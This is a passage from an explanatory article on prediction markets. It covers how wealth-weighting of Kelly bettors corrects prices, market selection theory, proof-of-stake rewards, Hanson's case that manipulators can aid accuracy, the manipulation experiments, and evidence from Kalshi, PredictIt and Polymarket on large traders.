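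The correction follows from the formulas above. After a yes, trader i's share of the money changes from wᵢ to wᵢ × pᵢ/π. This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities from evidence, if each trader's wealth share is treated as the probability that this trader has the right forecast. The revised probability is the old one times the chance the trader gave to yes, divided by the wealth-weighted average chance given to yes, which is the price. In Ana's market, the shares move from 80/10/10 to about 62/18/21. If a similar question comes up next and nobody has changed their mind, the price will be 0.47 rather than 0.39.

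Over a series of questions these changes multiply. A trader's share after T questions is their starting share times, for every question, the probability they gave to what happened divided by the probability the price gave to it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the sum is a difference of log losses:

ln(final share) = ln(starting share) + (market's total log loss) − (trader's total log loss)

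No one can own more than all the money, so the final share is at most 1 and its logarithm is at most 0. Rearranging gives

market's total log loss ≤ trader's total log loss + ln(1/starting share)

The inequality holds for every trader at once, including whoever turns out to be the best, and for any sequence of outcomes, even one an opponent picks to make the market do badly. If the best trader starts with 10% of the money, the market's total loss can exceed that trader's by at most 2.3. The limit is 4.6 if the trader starts with 1%, and 13.8 with a millionth. These limits don't grow with the number of questions, so over a thousand questions a gap of 4.6 averages less than 0.005 per question.

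Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated the process with 100 Kelly bettors who started with equal wealth. Each had a fixed belief about an event's probability, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the event had a 50% chance of happening in each round. Although no trader's belief changed, the price closely followed the observed frequency of the event, because money kept moving to traders whose beliefs fitted the results. After 15 rounds in which the event happened 10 times, the wealthiest traders were those who put its probability at about two-thirds. When traders staked only a fifth of the Kelly amount, the price kept fluctuating and depended too heavily on recent results.

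### How long the correction takes

The bound can also hide a long wait. Suppose one trader knows that a certain kind of event happens 70% of the time but has only 1% of the money. The other 99% belongs to someone who always says 50%. The opening price is 0.502. Each question multiplies the ratio of the first trader's wealth to the second's by 0.7/0.5 after a yes and by 0.3/0.5 after a no. The logarithm of the ratio therefore grows by an average of

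0.7 × ln(1.4) + 0.3 × ln(0.6) = 0.082

per question. To catch up, it has to grow by ln 99, or 4.6, which takes about 56 settled questions. At that point the price is 0.60, still only halfway to the truth.

Fifty-six questions is an average, and luck makes a big difference. In about one run in seven, the informed trader will still have 5% of the money or less at that point. An informed trader with a smaller advantage needs many more questions, about 230 if the true chance is 60% and about 920 if it is 55%.

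The questions also have to settle. Presidential elections happen every four years, so 56 of them take 224 years. A trader can bet on other things in the meantime, but forecasts of fifty state results on one election night share most of their errors and count as far fewer than fifty questions.

Winnings also have to stay in the market. If the informed trader takes out 7.9% of their money after each question, to live on or to invest elsewhere, the ratio stays the same on average. New money can also cancel the gains. If newcomers who put the probability at 50% supplied a tenth of all the money before each question, they would cut the informed trader's share by 10% each time, more than the 8.6% it typically gains. A rich trader who replaces every loss from a salary or another business can keep the same weight indefinitely, however poor their forecasts.

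For redistribution to help, the same person also has to remain accurate. If accuracy carried over from question to question as little as it did in Becker's picture-guessing experiments, redistribution would only reward luck. The model also leaves out strategy by assuming that traders ignore their own effect on the price. That assumption is odd for someone with 80% of the money, and it fails for a trader who is trying to move the price.

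### Do accurate traders survive?

Economists studied this problem well before online prediction markets, under the name of market selection. The old idea was that markets weed out people who misjudge, because they lose money. *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000) reports in its abstract that Blume and Easley showed in 1992 that this can fail. If everyone saves at the same rate, people who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth end up with all the wealth. If no one bets this way, the richest need not be the most accurate, because a better betting strategy can make up for worse judgement.

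Sandroni's own result was more favourable. He let people choose how much to save as well as what to buy, and found that, among equally patient people, those who survive have correct beliefs, provided that someone in the market has them. Blume and Easley extended this in 2006 to any economy with limited total wealth and complete markets, where people can trade claims on every possible future, as they describe in *Market Competition and Selection* (2007). There, attitudes to risk have no effect on who survives. People who are sure that a particular run of events won't happen will sell their claims on it cheaply, so if it does happen, those who thought it possible own everything.

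The result can fail when markets are incomplete. Blume and Easley give the example of optimists who push the price of an asset so high that well-informed people sensibly choose to spend more now and invest less. The well-informed then lose wealth share because they save less, even though they are right about the asset. Prediction markets are far from complete, since they list only some questions and many of the people in them earn and spend most of their money elsewhere.

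Even when accurate traders survive, the price may be inaccurate. *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Kets, Pennock and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which the true chance is 0.6 and two traders believe it is 0.3 and 0.8. If both are full Kelly bettors, the trader at 0.8 has the lower log loss and eventually takes all the money, so the price ends up at 0.8. This satisfies the bound above, which compares the market only with its best single trader, but the expected log loss per question is 0.105 higher than a forecast of 0.6 would get. A plain average of the two beliefs, 0.55, would be only 0.005 higher.

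In simulations by Kets and colleagues, the outcome changed when both traders bet just 1% of the Kelly amount. Both survived, with about 40% and 60% of the wealth on average, and the average price was 0.6, the true chance. This happens because the trader with the lower belief tends to win money back when the price drifts above 0.6, and the trader with the higher belief does when it drifts below. Kets and colleagues proved that a market where both traders survive can only balance at the true chance, but their claim that small bets lead there is a conjecture. The result also requires the true chance to lie between the two beliefs. If it lies outside them, the trader whose belief is closer to it ends up with all the wealth, whatever the size of the bets.

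*The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* argues that when a market picks out the most accurate person, it loses the benefit of opposite errors cancelling out. In terms of the diversity identity, full Kelly betting lowers the average individual error but ends with no diversity. Cautious betting keeps some diversity, but it moves money from bad judges to good ones more slowly. So a market whose weights correct themselves quickly tends to finish with an effective number of forecasters close to 1.

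### News and limited money

News, too, can give the wrong people more influence. *Price Reaction to Information with Heterogeneous Beliefs and Wealth Effects* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2015) gives the example of a football match between Italy and Denmark. Traders start with different hunches, and before trading begins they learn of an injury that favours Italy. Everyone revises their belief correctly. But Italy contracts now cost more, so Italy's supporters can afford fewer of them, while Denmark's supporters can afford more of theirs. For both contracts to sell in equal numbers, some traders who had leaned towards Denmark must switch to Italy. The trader who sets the price is now someone whose first hunch was less favourable to Italy.

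As a result, the price moves less than the evidence warrants. Suppose people's initial estimates of Italy's chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with money spread evenly across them, and everyone bets all they have. Without news, the price is 0.50. News that is four times as likely if Italy is going to win as if it isn't should move a person from 0.50 to 0.80, but the price rises only to 0.67. With Kelly bettors, it would rise to 0.72. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that the effect appears whenever wealthier traders are willing to take more risk, and that it grows with the spread of opinion. It fits the favourite-longshot bias seen at racetracks and in prediction markets, where prices put favourites too low and outsiders too high.

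### Rewards that ignore judgement

Proof-of-stake payments also change people's future weight, but the payments don't depend on judgement. Suppose the participant drawn to propose each block receives R new tokens. If someone holds a share s of N tokens, their share rises to (sN + R)/(N + R) with probability s and falls to sN/(N + R) otherwise. Their expected share is s × (sN + R)/(N + R) + (1 − s) × sN/(N + R), which simplifies to s.

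Each holder's expected share of the supply stays the same, however many coins they hold. Roşu and Saleh (2021), in *Evolution of Shares in a Proof-of-Stake Cryptocurrency*, illustrate this with ten people who have one coin each. After one reward of one coin, each person has a 10% chance of holding 2/11 of the supply and a 90% chance of holding 1/11, for an average of 10%. A large holder wins more often but also loses more percentage points each time someone else wins.

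Actual shares can still end up far from the average. Fanti, Kogan and colleagues (2018), in *Compounding of Wealth in Proof-of-Stake Cryptocurrencies*, considered what would have happened if Bitcoin had used proof of stake with its original settings, an initial pool of 50 coins and a reward of 50 per block. Someone who started with a third of the coins would probably have ended up with almost everything or almost nothing, by luck alone. They found that, for a fixed total payout, the fairest schedule increases rewards in proportion to the pool. In their example, this cut the variance of the final share to a tenth.

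Roşu and Saleh find that participants' shares change little in networks whose rewards are small compared with the existing supply. If a network starts with N coins and each reward is one coin, the variance of a participant's eventual share is s(1 − s)/(N + 1), where s is their starting share. Fanti and colleagues' Bitcoin example corresponds to N = 1. If the starting supply is 2,000 times the reward, someone with a third of it will typically end within about one percentage point of a third.

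This stability is welcome in a ledger, but when stake is used to judge facts, a bad starting distribution of weight stays bad. If the true chance in Ana's market was 0.7, one settled question would cut her expected share from 80% to 71%, because she put it at 0.3. A proof-of-stake reward would leave her expected share at 80%, whatever she thought. Roşu and Saleh warn against reading their result as support for stake-based voting in general, because the people with the most tokens may not have the relevant information. Their model covers only updates to a blockchain, which anyone can check.

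## Hanson's case for markets and the dispute over manipulation

The price formula for Kelly bettors assumes that people bet according to their beliefs. Someone who wants the public to see a particular price has no reason to do that, and weighting by money seems to work worst when that person is rich. But Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who did much to develop prediction markets, argues that people who try to manipulate a market make its prices more accurate on average.

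### Paying for error

In *Prediction Markets, with Robin Hanson*, a 2026 Cato Institute podcast interview, Hanson traces his interest in such markets to the years before the World Wide Web, when he worked with people who hoped that such a web would improve public debate by making criticism easier to find. He says he came to doubt that this would be enough and wondered whether betting could produce an honest consensus.

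A bettor who is wrong pays the person who was right, whereas a pundit who is wrong usually loses little. People who know something the price doesn't yet reflect have a reason to bet because they can expect a profit, while people who know little can expect a loss and are free to stay out. Hanson repeats a poker player's rule that anyone who can't find the fool at the table is the fool and should leave. In a poll, by contrast, ill-informed people count as much as everyone else.

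Hanson calls people who trade on information wolves. Two wolves can't both profit from each other, so they look for sheep, who trade for other reasons. Savers who buy shares with every pay cheque and sell them in retirement are sheep, because they trade whether or not the price is right. More sheep mean more profit for wolves, so more wolves enter the market and they work harder to find information.

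Real prediction markets contain both informed traders and noise traders. *Price Formation in Field Prediction Markets* (2022) identified a subset of traders whose trades added significant information to the price, while the combined effect of all other trades looked like noise. Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, examined 41.6 million trades on Kalshi, a large US exchange. Traders there bet too much on yes in markets that mostly settle no, and the resulting surplus covers what market makers (firms that stand ready to buy and sell) lose to better-informed traders.

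Uninformed bettors don't turn up for every question. In *Information Markets*, a 2006 collection edited by Hahn and Tetlock, Wolfers and Zitzewitz attributed most uninformed betting to entertainment and overconfidence, and noted that trading on one exchange fell off rapidly as the questions became more technical. Hanson makes a related complaint that Kalshi and Polymarket earn their money mostly from people who enjoy betting or want to reduce a risk, so they mostly list questions those people like. He would rather have people who need an answer subsidise a market on their question.

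Informed traders can also drive away the uninformed traders they profit from. Hanson defends trading on inside information, arguing that it makes prices more accurate, and accepts that some outsiders will stop trading as a result. But if those outsiders were the ones losing money to informed traders, their exit also removes the reward for further research.

Hanson compares markets with other ways of getting a forecast. Companies already pay for friendly research, and advertisers provide much of the news media's revenue, so he thinks it unfair to demand that markets alone be beyond influence. In his chapter of Hahn and Tetlock's book, he said that markets had done well in every known head-to-head field comparison, for instance against official weather forecasts and film columnists. By 2026 he was more cautious, describing markets as "either about as good or substantially better".

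### A manipulator as a sheep

In Hanson's terms, a manipulator is a sheep, because manipulators trade for a reason other than information. Hanson and Oprea (2009) worked this out in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* by adding a manipulator to the economist Albert Kyle's 1985 model.

In Kyle's model, informed traders know what a contract is worth, and noise traders place random orders. Market makers see only the total of all orders and set the price at the contract's expected value given that total. Heavy net buying could come from informed traders or noise traders, so the market makers raise the price by less than they would if they knew the buyers were informed.

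With n informed traders who all know the true value, the standard results are

each informed trader's average profit = σᵥσᵤ / (√n × (n + 1))

variance of the remaining price error = σᵥ² / (n + 1)

Here σᵥ is the typical size of the gap between the true value and the price before trading, and σᵤ is the typical size of the noise traders' combined order. The noise, σᵤ, affects the profits but not the error. If noise doubles, informed traders trade twice as much, because they can hide larger orders among the random ones.

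Suppose the price typically starts 20 cents from the true value, noise orders typically add up to 1,000 contracts, and it costs $35 to find out the true value. Two people will pay for the research, because each earns $47 on average from trading, while with three each would earn only $29. The remaining error is typically 11.5 cents. If manipulators' trades then double the noise to 2,000 contracts, four people will pay for the research, because each earns $40 on average, and the typical error falls to 8.9 cents.

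In Hanson and Oprea's model, a manipulator has a target price and a penalty that grows with the square of the price's distance from it. Other traders are unsure what the target is. Hanson and Oprea find that the average target doesn't affect prices, because traders allow for it, and that greater uncertainty about the target can make prices more accurate on average by making it more profitable to be informed.

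None of this prevents a particular manipulator from succeeding. In the example with four informed traders, every 1,000 contracts that the market makers didn't expect move the price by 4 cents, whoever buys them, so a manipulator who buys 5,000 moves it by 20 cents. In *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson accepts that more buying means a higher price after the fact, but argues that the possibility of manipulation makes the price more accurate when averaged in advance over everything a manipulator might want.

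A reader of the post asked why the mechanism that neutralises manipulators doesn't also neutralise insiders, if nobody can tell them apart. It does to some extent. In Kyle's model with n informed traders, the price moves on average only n/(n + 1) of the way to the true value, or 80% with four traders and 67% with two.

The result depends on several assumptions. Hanson listed risk-neutral traders among them when he announced an early draft, *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (2004). Risk-neutral traders care only about average profit and don't mind large swings. The informed traders in Kyle's model never run out of money. Market makers also have to know the average amount of manipulation to expect and how much it varies. If they mistake a determined manipulator's trades for ordinary noise, they move the price too far.

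Hanson names two exceptions in his chapter. One is a market in which all the traders are very risk-averse. If at least a few have plenty of money, he argues, they will take the other side of the manipulator's bets. The other is a market where large errors tend to occur when errors do the most harm. Terrorists might push down the price of a bet that an attack will occur mainly when they plan a big one, and the forecast could then become more accurate on average while missing the attacks that matter most. Hanson proposes having the market estimate the damage from an attack as well as whether one will occur.

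### What it costs to push a price

On an ordinary exchange, the cost of moving a price depends on what other traders will accept. Hanson designed a rule that lets a sponsor fix this cost in advance, the logarithmic market scoring rule. A program always offers to sell both contracts, so traders never have to wait for a partner. If it has sold y yes contracts and n no contracts, it computes

C = b × ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

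and charges each trader the amount by which their purchase raises C. The sponsor chooses b, which sets the market's liquidity, or how much money it takes to move the price. The price of the next yes contract is the rate at which C rises with y:

price of yes = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

Before anyone trades, both totals are zero and the price is 0.50. With b = 100, a manipulator who wants to raise the price to 0.90 has to buy 100 × ln 9, or about 220, yes contracts. This raises C from 100 × ln 2 to 100 × ln 10, so the manipulator pays 100 × ln 5, or about $161. If the true probability was 0.50, the contracts pay out $110 on average, and the manipulator loses about $51.

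Someone with good evidence that the chance is 0.90 pays the same $161 for the same move, and gains about $37 on average. The cost of moving the price depends on the market's liquidity and how far the price moves. With b = 10,000, the manipulator would pay $16,100 and lose $5,100 on average. Being right affects a trader's return only when the market settles, possibly months later.

A trader who moves the price from p to q makes b × ln(q/p) if the event happens and b × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't, where a negative amount is a loss. This is b times the improvement in log loss over the previous price. Since log loss is a proper scoring rule, a trader with enough money who ignores later trades does best by moving the price to their own belief. The sponsor pays for the total improvement, which is at most b × ln 2 for a market that opens at 0.50, or $69 here. Hanson wants people who need information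 to pay this kind of subsidy.

The rule also determines how much anyone can earn by undoing a manipulation. If 0.50 was the right price and another trader moves the price back there, that trader's average gain equals the manipulator's average loss.

| Price pushed from 0.50 to | Manipulator pays | Manipulator's average loss, and the corrector's average gain | Corrector pays | Corrector's average return |
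|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | $10.54 | $0.50 | $9.53 | 5% |
| 0.60 | $22.31 | $2.04 | $18.23 | 11% |
| 0.70 | $51.08 | $8.72 | $33.65 | 26% |
| 0.90 | $160.94 | $51.08 | $58.78 | 87% |

Correcting a large price push takes much less money than the push did and returns 87% on average. But the profit shrinks roughly with the square of the size of the push, so a five-point push offers only 50 cents to a trader who notices it and is confident enough to bet against it. The informed traders in Hanson's argument therefore have good reason to correct a manipulated price of 0.90 and almost none to correct one of 0.55.

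Raising b makes the rewards larger, but small traders can then hardly move the price. With b = 10,000 and a price of 0.90, a trader who spends $100 on "no" lowers the price only to 0.89. A more liquid market is more expensive to manipulate, but correcting its price also takes traders with more money.

### Manipulation in the laboratory

Hanson, Oprea and Porter tested the idea with paid volunteers in *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market* (2006). Traders bought and sold an asset worth 0, 40 or 100, and each knew one value it did not have. If the asset was worth 40, some traders knew it wasn't 0, so the remaining values averaged 70, and others knew it wasn't 100, so the remaining values averaged 20. They could arrive at 40 only by pooling what they knew. In some markets, the experimenters promised part of the group a bonus for higher prices.

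These manipulators offered to pay more, but prices were no less accurate than in markets without them. The other traders compensated for the bias by changing the prices at which they would accept a trade. Here they knew that manipulators were present and could guess the direction of their bias, as the theory requires.

The experiment's design comes from Plott and Sunder's 1988 work, which seemed to show that markets pool scattered clues of this kind. *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?* (2020) repeated that work with a larger sample and largely failed to reproduce its main findings, although markets with a modified design did pool information well. This weakens the 2006 result a little, because if an undisturbed market pools clues only moderately well, manipulators have less accuracy to reduce.

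In *Can Manipulators Mislead Market Observers?*, Hanson, Oprea, Porter and others also studied how manipulation affects people who rely on market prices. Outsiders with no information of their own forecast an asset's value from market prices alone. The prices helped them considerably, even though they reflected only part of what traders knew. The researchers then paid some traders according to the outsiders' forecasts. These traders tried to shift prices, but there was no evidence that the forecasts got worse.

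Porter later worked on an experiment with the opposite result. Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, found that well-funded traders whose only aim was manipulation could destroy a market's ability to pool information and could mislead people who forecast from its prices. The difference is roughly what the theory's assumptions imply. Other traders can profit from a manipulator whose desire to move the price is modest compared with their funds, but a manipulator with enough money and no concern for losses can outlast them.

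### Prices that stayed pushed

Laboratory markets last minutes and involve a handful of people, so they don't show how long a manipulated price lasts when traders have other things to do. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested this on Manifold, a website with thousands of markets, mostly on questions its users write. At the time, users traded in mana, a currency they could buy at 100 to the dollar and donate to charity but not convert back into cash.

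Between December 2023 and April 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi picked 817 markets with at least ten traders each and randomly assigned them to three groups. In one group they bought yes until the price rose by five percentage points, in another they bought no until it fell by five, and they left the third group alone. Because the assignment was random, a lasting price gap between the first two groups must come from the trades.

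| Time since the trade | Gap between the groups pushed up and pushed down |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points |
| 7 days | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

Other traders undid about a quarter of the push in a week and less than half of it in two months. These results contradict Wolfers and Zitzewitz, who wrote in an earlier review that manipulation attempts had little visible effect on prices except during a short transition.

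Rasooly and Rozzi pushed prices only in markets that would cost 200 mana, or $2, or less to move. Manifold sets prices with a formula that keeps the product of the platform's yes and no reserves constant, which differs from Hanson's rule but works similarly. With reserves of 1,000 each, pushing the price from 0.50 to 0.55 costs about 105 mana. If 0.50 was right, whoever moved the price back could expect to make 5 mana, or five cents. Automated traders that look for mispriced markets do much of the trading on Manifold, but they had little to gain and no way of knowing whether the last buyer had information, so it isn't surprising that they left many of these prices alone.

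Markets with more traders recovered faster. After a week, traders had undone 33% of the push in markets with at least the median number of traders, against 17% in the rest. In the busiest quarter of markets by number of traders, the figure was 37%. Traders also undid more of the push on questions that appeared on Metaculus, a separate forecasting site (47%, against 23% for the others), although the Metaculus group was small and chance could account for that gap. The gap is in the direction Rasooly and Rozzi expected. In their model, a push lasts longer when traders take the price itself as evidence, and an outside forecast gives traders something to check the price against.

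In a follow-up with 110 markets in a currency that users could redeem for dollars, moving a price by four points cost an average of $15.72. Prices recovered somewhat faster than in the main experiment, but they had not fully recovered six days later. The faster recovery may only reflect heavier trading in these markets, and the estimates are rough because there were so few markets.

Manipulation of this size does little harm to accuracy. If a price of 0.50 was right, pushing it to 0.55 worsens its expected Brier score by 0.0025, and what remains of the push after two months worsens it by less than 0.001. The harm is greater for someone who acts when a price crosses a threshold, or who reads a headline saying that one candidate has moved ahead.

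The experiment is also weaker evidence against Hanson's theory than it first appears. Hanson and Oprea's result concerns average accuracy when traders expect manipulation, and in their model unexpected orders do move the price. Traders on Manifold had little reason to expect two economists to push hundreds of prices at random. The experiment does refute the belief that any push will soon vanish because somebody will profit from reversing it.

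Larger attempts to push a price may well fade sooner. Wolfers and Zitzewitz mention sales in October 2004 that drove a contract on George W. Bush's re-election from 53 cents to 10, and other traders reversed the fall within a day. Anyone who thought 53 cents was right could expect to quintuple their money by buying at 10. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that a very large push would look implausible and fade, and that a manipulator who made a series of smaller ones would do better than they did. They didn't test either idea.

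### A whale with a fixed opinion

*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulated an election market with 100 traders, who each received frequent, independent and mostly accurate signals, and one richer trader, or whale, who always valued the contract at 0.60 when the right value started at about 0.50. In this set-up, the whale needed about 40% of all the money in the market, or 67 times the average trader's budget, to cause a meaningful error.

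That threshold sounds reassuring, but it comes partly from giving the whale such a mild opinion. Smart and colleagues also derived a formula for where the price settles:

price error = whale's share of the money × whale's error

If the price is again the wealth-weighted average of Kelly bettors' beliefs, and everyone but one whale is right on average, a whale with 40% of the money and an error of ten points moves the price four points away from the true probability. A whale who bets as if a 50% event were certain has an error of 50 points, and can move the price five points with only 10% of the money.

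Kyle's model and this one give different answers mainly because they make different assumptions about the other traders' money and attitude to risk. Traders who don't mind risk and never run out of money bet until they can no longer profit from the mispricing. Traders who protect their wealth bet only a fraction of it, as Kelly bettors do, and stop while the price is still wrong. Smart and colleagues call the distortion temporary, but their formula describes a price that has stopped moving, so the error lasts as long as the whale keeps its opinion and its share of the money.

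The informed traders in the simulation profited from the whale, which supports half of Hanson's argument. The simulation could not test the other half, that such profits attract more informed traders and better information, because the number of traders was fixed and none of them could pay to learn more.

Smart and colleagues then let the 100 traders give some weight to the market price when forming their opinions, with a whale holding 30% of the money. Giving the price a small or moderate weight hardly changed how fast it recovered from a shock. When traders followed the price completely, it swung back and forth and took longer to settle. Mild copying probably did little harm because new, independent evidence arrived at every step. In Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations, traders have fixed opinions of their own and receive no new evidence, and those who follow the price completely never correct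 it.

### Whether anyone will push back

A corrector's reward comes only from the manipulator's losses, while the manipulator's reward may come from outside the market. Hanson's blog post answers the writer Matt Yglasias, who had objected that coal and oil companies might gladly lose money on a climate market if it weakened support for clean energy laws. Suppose such a company pushes the price from 0.50 to 0.90 every morning for a month, and other traders restore it every evening. With b = 100, the company loses about $1,500 on average, a trivial sum for an oil company. With b = 100,000, it loses about $1.5 million, which it might still be willing to pay.

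Hanson's argument is strongest here, though. The company would lose $51 a day, or $51,000 in the larger market, to whoever restored the price first. Traders would compete for this money, so the price would stay at 0.90 for less and less of each day. Repeated manipulation alerts traders to the opportunity in a way that a single small push, as in the Manifold experiment, does not.

Free entry matters for the same reason. Wolfers and Zitzewitz note that a company may want to keep an internal market's forecasts secret, so it can't let in outsiders who would profit from correcting them. If becoming informed is also expensive, the few employees who trade may not be able to offset the trades of a colleague with an interest in the result.

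Traders who correct a manipulated price usually also have to wait for their return. On a question that settles in two years, the 5% average return for undoing a five-point push comes to less than 3% a year, with a large chance of losing the whole bet. A 5% fee on withdrawals, which Manifold charged on its cash markets, would wipe out the gain. Selling earlier helps only if the price has recovered by then, which depends on other traders noticing the same error. Rasooly and Rozzi acknowledge that very long-running markets may be relatively easy to manipulate. They excluded questions that settled after 2025 from their main experiment because such markets are less typical of other platforms.

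Finally, an accurate price is useful only if people believe it. *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* reports experiments in which managers made too little use of the information in prices when there were manipulators in the market. Suspecting manipulation led them to choose worse policies even when there was none. This is awkward for Hanson, whose mechanism works best when everyone expects manipulators.

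## Whether large traders make prices more or less accurate

Exchanges log every trade and its result, so researchers can check how accurate prices are when a few people dominate the trading. The evidence is mixed, partly because a "large" trader can mean someone who trades often, has a lot of money at risk or tends to bet correctly, and these are often different people.

### Activity, wealth and skill

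Rothschild and Sethi (2015), in *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure*, examined every trade in the 2012 US presidential market on the Intrade exchange. The market had 6,300 accounts, identified only by number, and the largest 63 accounted for 67% of the volume. Four of the accounts show how little one can learn about a trader from volume.

| Account | Contracts traded | Most money at risk at one time | Profit or loss |
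|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,961,242 | $9,877 | +$61,871 |
| B | 2,062,908 | $6,882,186 | −$6,882,186 |
| C | 1,380,406 | $737 | +$11,921 |
| D | 321,818 | $2,099,441 | +$867,059 |

Account A was the busiest in the market, yet it took almost no position on who would win. Intrade's contracts paid $10 if the named candidate won. Whenever the candidates' prices added up to more than $10, account A sold contracts on all of them at almost the same moment. Selling Obama at $6.10 and Romney at $4.00, for example, brings in $10.10 and costs at most $10, because only one of them can win. Such trades keep the prices consistent but aren't based on a view of Obama's chances.

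Accounts B and D did bet on the outcome, B on Romney and D mostly on Obama. In a market of Kelly bettors, a trader's weight is proportional to wealth times confidence, so B and D would have had far more influence than A on the level of the price. D made the largest profit in the market, but one election isn't enough to tell whether that was skill.

The same split appears on Polymarket. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* found that only three wallets were among both the 100 that traded the most money and the 100 that traded in the most events.

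### Kalshi's busiest traders in 2024

The strongest evidence that concentrated trading is harmless, or even helpful, comes from Crane and Strumpf, who studied Kalshi's election markets from 4 October to 5 November 2024. Kalshi, which has a commercial interest in the answer, supplied the records with names removed. Purchases over that period came to $338 million. Crane and Strumpf grouped about 200,000 users by how many trades they made.

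| Trades made | Share of users | Share of volume | Return per dollar traded, after fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | −55.9% |
| 2–10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | −9.6% |
| 11–100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | −9.5% |
| 101–5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | −1.6% |
| More than 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | +1.5% |

About 400 people accounted for 79% of the trading volume and earned the best returns. Users who traded only once did worst. They put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris, and only 27.5% of their bets won, compared with the 44% implied by the prices they paid.

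Crane and Strumpf do not claim that influence in this market goes to the people who judge best, although it looks that way. They point out that people whose first bet loses may stop trading, which sorts losers into the less active groups. About half of the difference in returns between the groups comes from which candidate they backed in an election that Donald Trump won. Active traders also buy and sell the same contracts repeatedly, which inflates their volume and pulls their return per dollar towards zero.

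Crane and Strumpf claim that heavy traders' bets did not follow their politics. Critics had argued in 2024 that the markets were biased towards Trump because their users were unrepresentative. Kalshi's users were unrepresentative, since 86% were men and half were under 30. But if the price is an average of beliefs weighted by dollars, an unrepresentative crowd distorts it only when politics affects the beliefs of people with a lot of money in the market.

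Crane and Strumpf estimated each trader's party from the 2024 vote in their home area, counting someone from an area that voted 80% Republican as 0.8 of a Republican and 0.2 of a Democrat. Among people with ten trades or fewer, Republicans put about 7 percentage points more of their money on Republican candidates than Democrats did. The gap was 4.5 points among those with 11 to 100 trades and disappeared among those with more than 100.

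Much of this heavy trading was more like account A's than a forecaster's. Among people with more than 100 trades, four-fifths of the volume came from accounts that held substantial positions on both sides. These accounts won 50.7% of the time at prices that implied 51.4%, so they paid roughly fair prices. Their profits probably came from trading on price movements rather than predicting the winner. The remaining fifth of the volume came from accounts that mostly backed one side, which won 59.6% of the time at prices that implied 51.0%. But these traders still showed a partisan gap of 4.8 points, and Crane and Strumpf say one election isn't enough to distinguish their success from luck.

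A market maker who buys at 59 cents and sells at 60 all day can trade an enormous volume while mostly reflecting other people's opinions. Traders who account for 79% of the volume therefore don't necessarily have 79% of the influence on the price.

### Does capping stakes help?

If large stakes distort prices, limiting stakes should make them more accurate. PredictIt, a US exchange, limited each trader to $850 per contract in the 2024 election, while Kalshi, Polymarket and the British exchange Betfair had no comparable cap. Crane and Strumpf scored the four exchanges' daily forecasts of the national race over the final month, along with forecasts from bookmakers and three poll-based models.

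| Forecaster | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Polymarket | 0.166 |
| Betfair | 0.176 |
| Bookmakers | 0.179 |
| Kalshi | 0.185 |
| PredictIt, capped at $850 | 0.219 |
| Silver Bulletin | 0.241 |
| FiveThirtyEight | 0.252 |
| The Economist | 0.252 |

Crane and Strumpf conclude that the cap kept profit-seeking traders from accounting for enough of the trading volume to set the price. They cite PredictIt's 2016 presidential market, where traders' politics visibly affected their trades. Registered Republicans put 58% of their shares on Trump, while registered Democrats put 36%.

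The 2024 scores are weaker evidence than they look, because they all depend on one result. PredictIt gave Trump an average chance of 53%, so when he won it scored about (1 − 0.53)² = 0.22, where lower is better. Polymarket's average of 59.5% gives about 0.16. Ranking the forecasters by score is almost the same as ranking them by how likely they thought a Trump win was. If Harris had won, PredictIt would have scored about 0.28 and Polymarket 0.35, and the poll-based models would have come first.

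Results below the national race suggest the cap played a smaller role. In Georgia and Wisconsin, PredictIt scored 0.193 against Kalshi's 0.182, and in two Senate races it scored 0.119 against 0.117. PredictIt also had high fees and restricted automatic trading (Schmitz and Rothschild, 2019, *Understanding market functionality and trading success*), either of which could have kept out the people who correct prices.

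Some evidence suggests that capped markets can work well. The Iowa Electronic Markets, a university-run exchange, limit each person to $500. Gruca and Rietz studied the exchange's 2020 presidential market and describe it as apparently efficient, though its traders often seemed to behave irrationally. A cap also makes it harder for one trader to stake a very large sum, an advantage the 2024 comparison couldn't reveal. To risk $6.9 million under an $850 limit, the owner of Intrade's account B would have needed about 8,100 accounts.

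Prices do seem to be less accurate when very little money is traded. Kalshi opened markets on 24 House districts six days before the 2024 election, and they attracted only $236,000 in total. Kalshi's prices there scored 0.241, worse than FiveThirtyEight's 0.192 (lower is better). In 19 Senate races with $10 million of purchases, Kalshi scored 0.090 and FiveThirtyEight scored 0.094. Six days of trading in 24 districts is a small sample, but the result fits Robin Hanson's view that traders do the research when there is money to be won.

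### Testing skill against luck

A more direct approach is to identify which traders are skilled and then examine how their orders affect prices. Roberto Gómez-Cram, Yunhan Guo, Theis Ingerslev Jensen and Howard Kung did this in an April 2026 working paper, using data on 1.72 million Polymarket accounts and $13.76 billion of trading between 2023 and 2025. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes their method in detail.

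Sign randomisation keeps the events, prices, sizes and timing of all an account's trades and replaces only the direction, buy or sell, with a random one. Trades on the same event flip together, because they are usually parts of one bet. The process is repeated 10,000 times, and if the random version does at least as well as the real one less than 5% of the time, the account is classed as a skilled winner.

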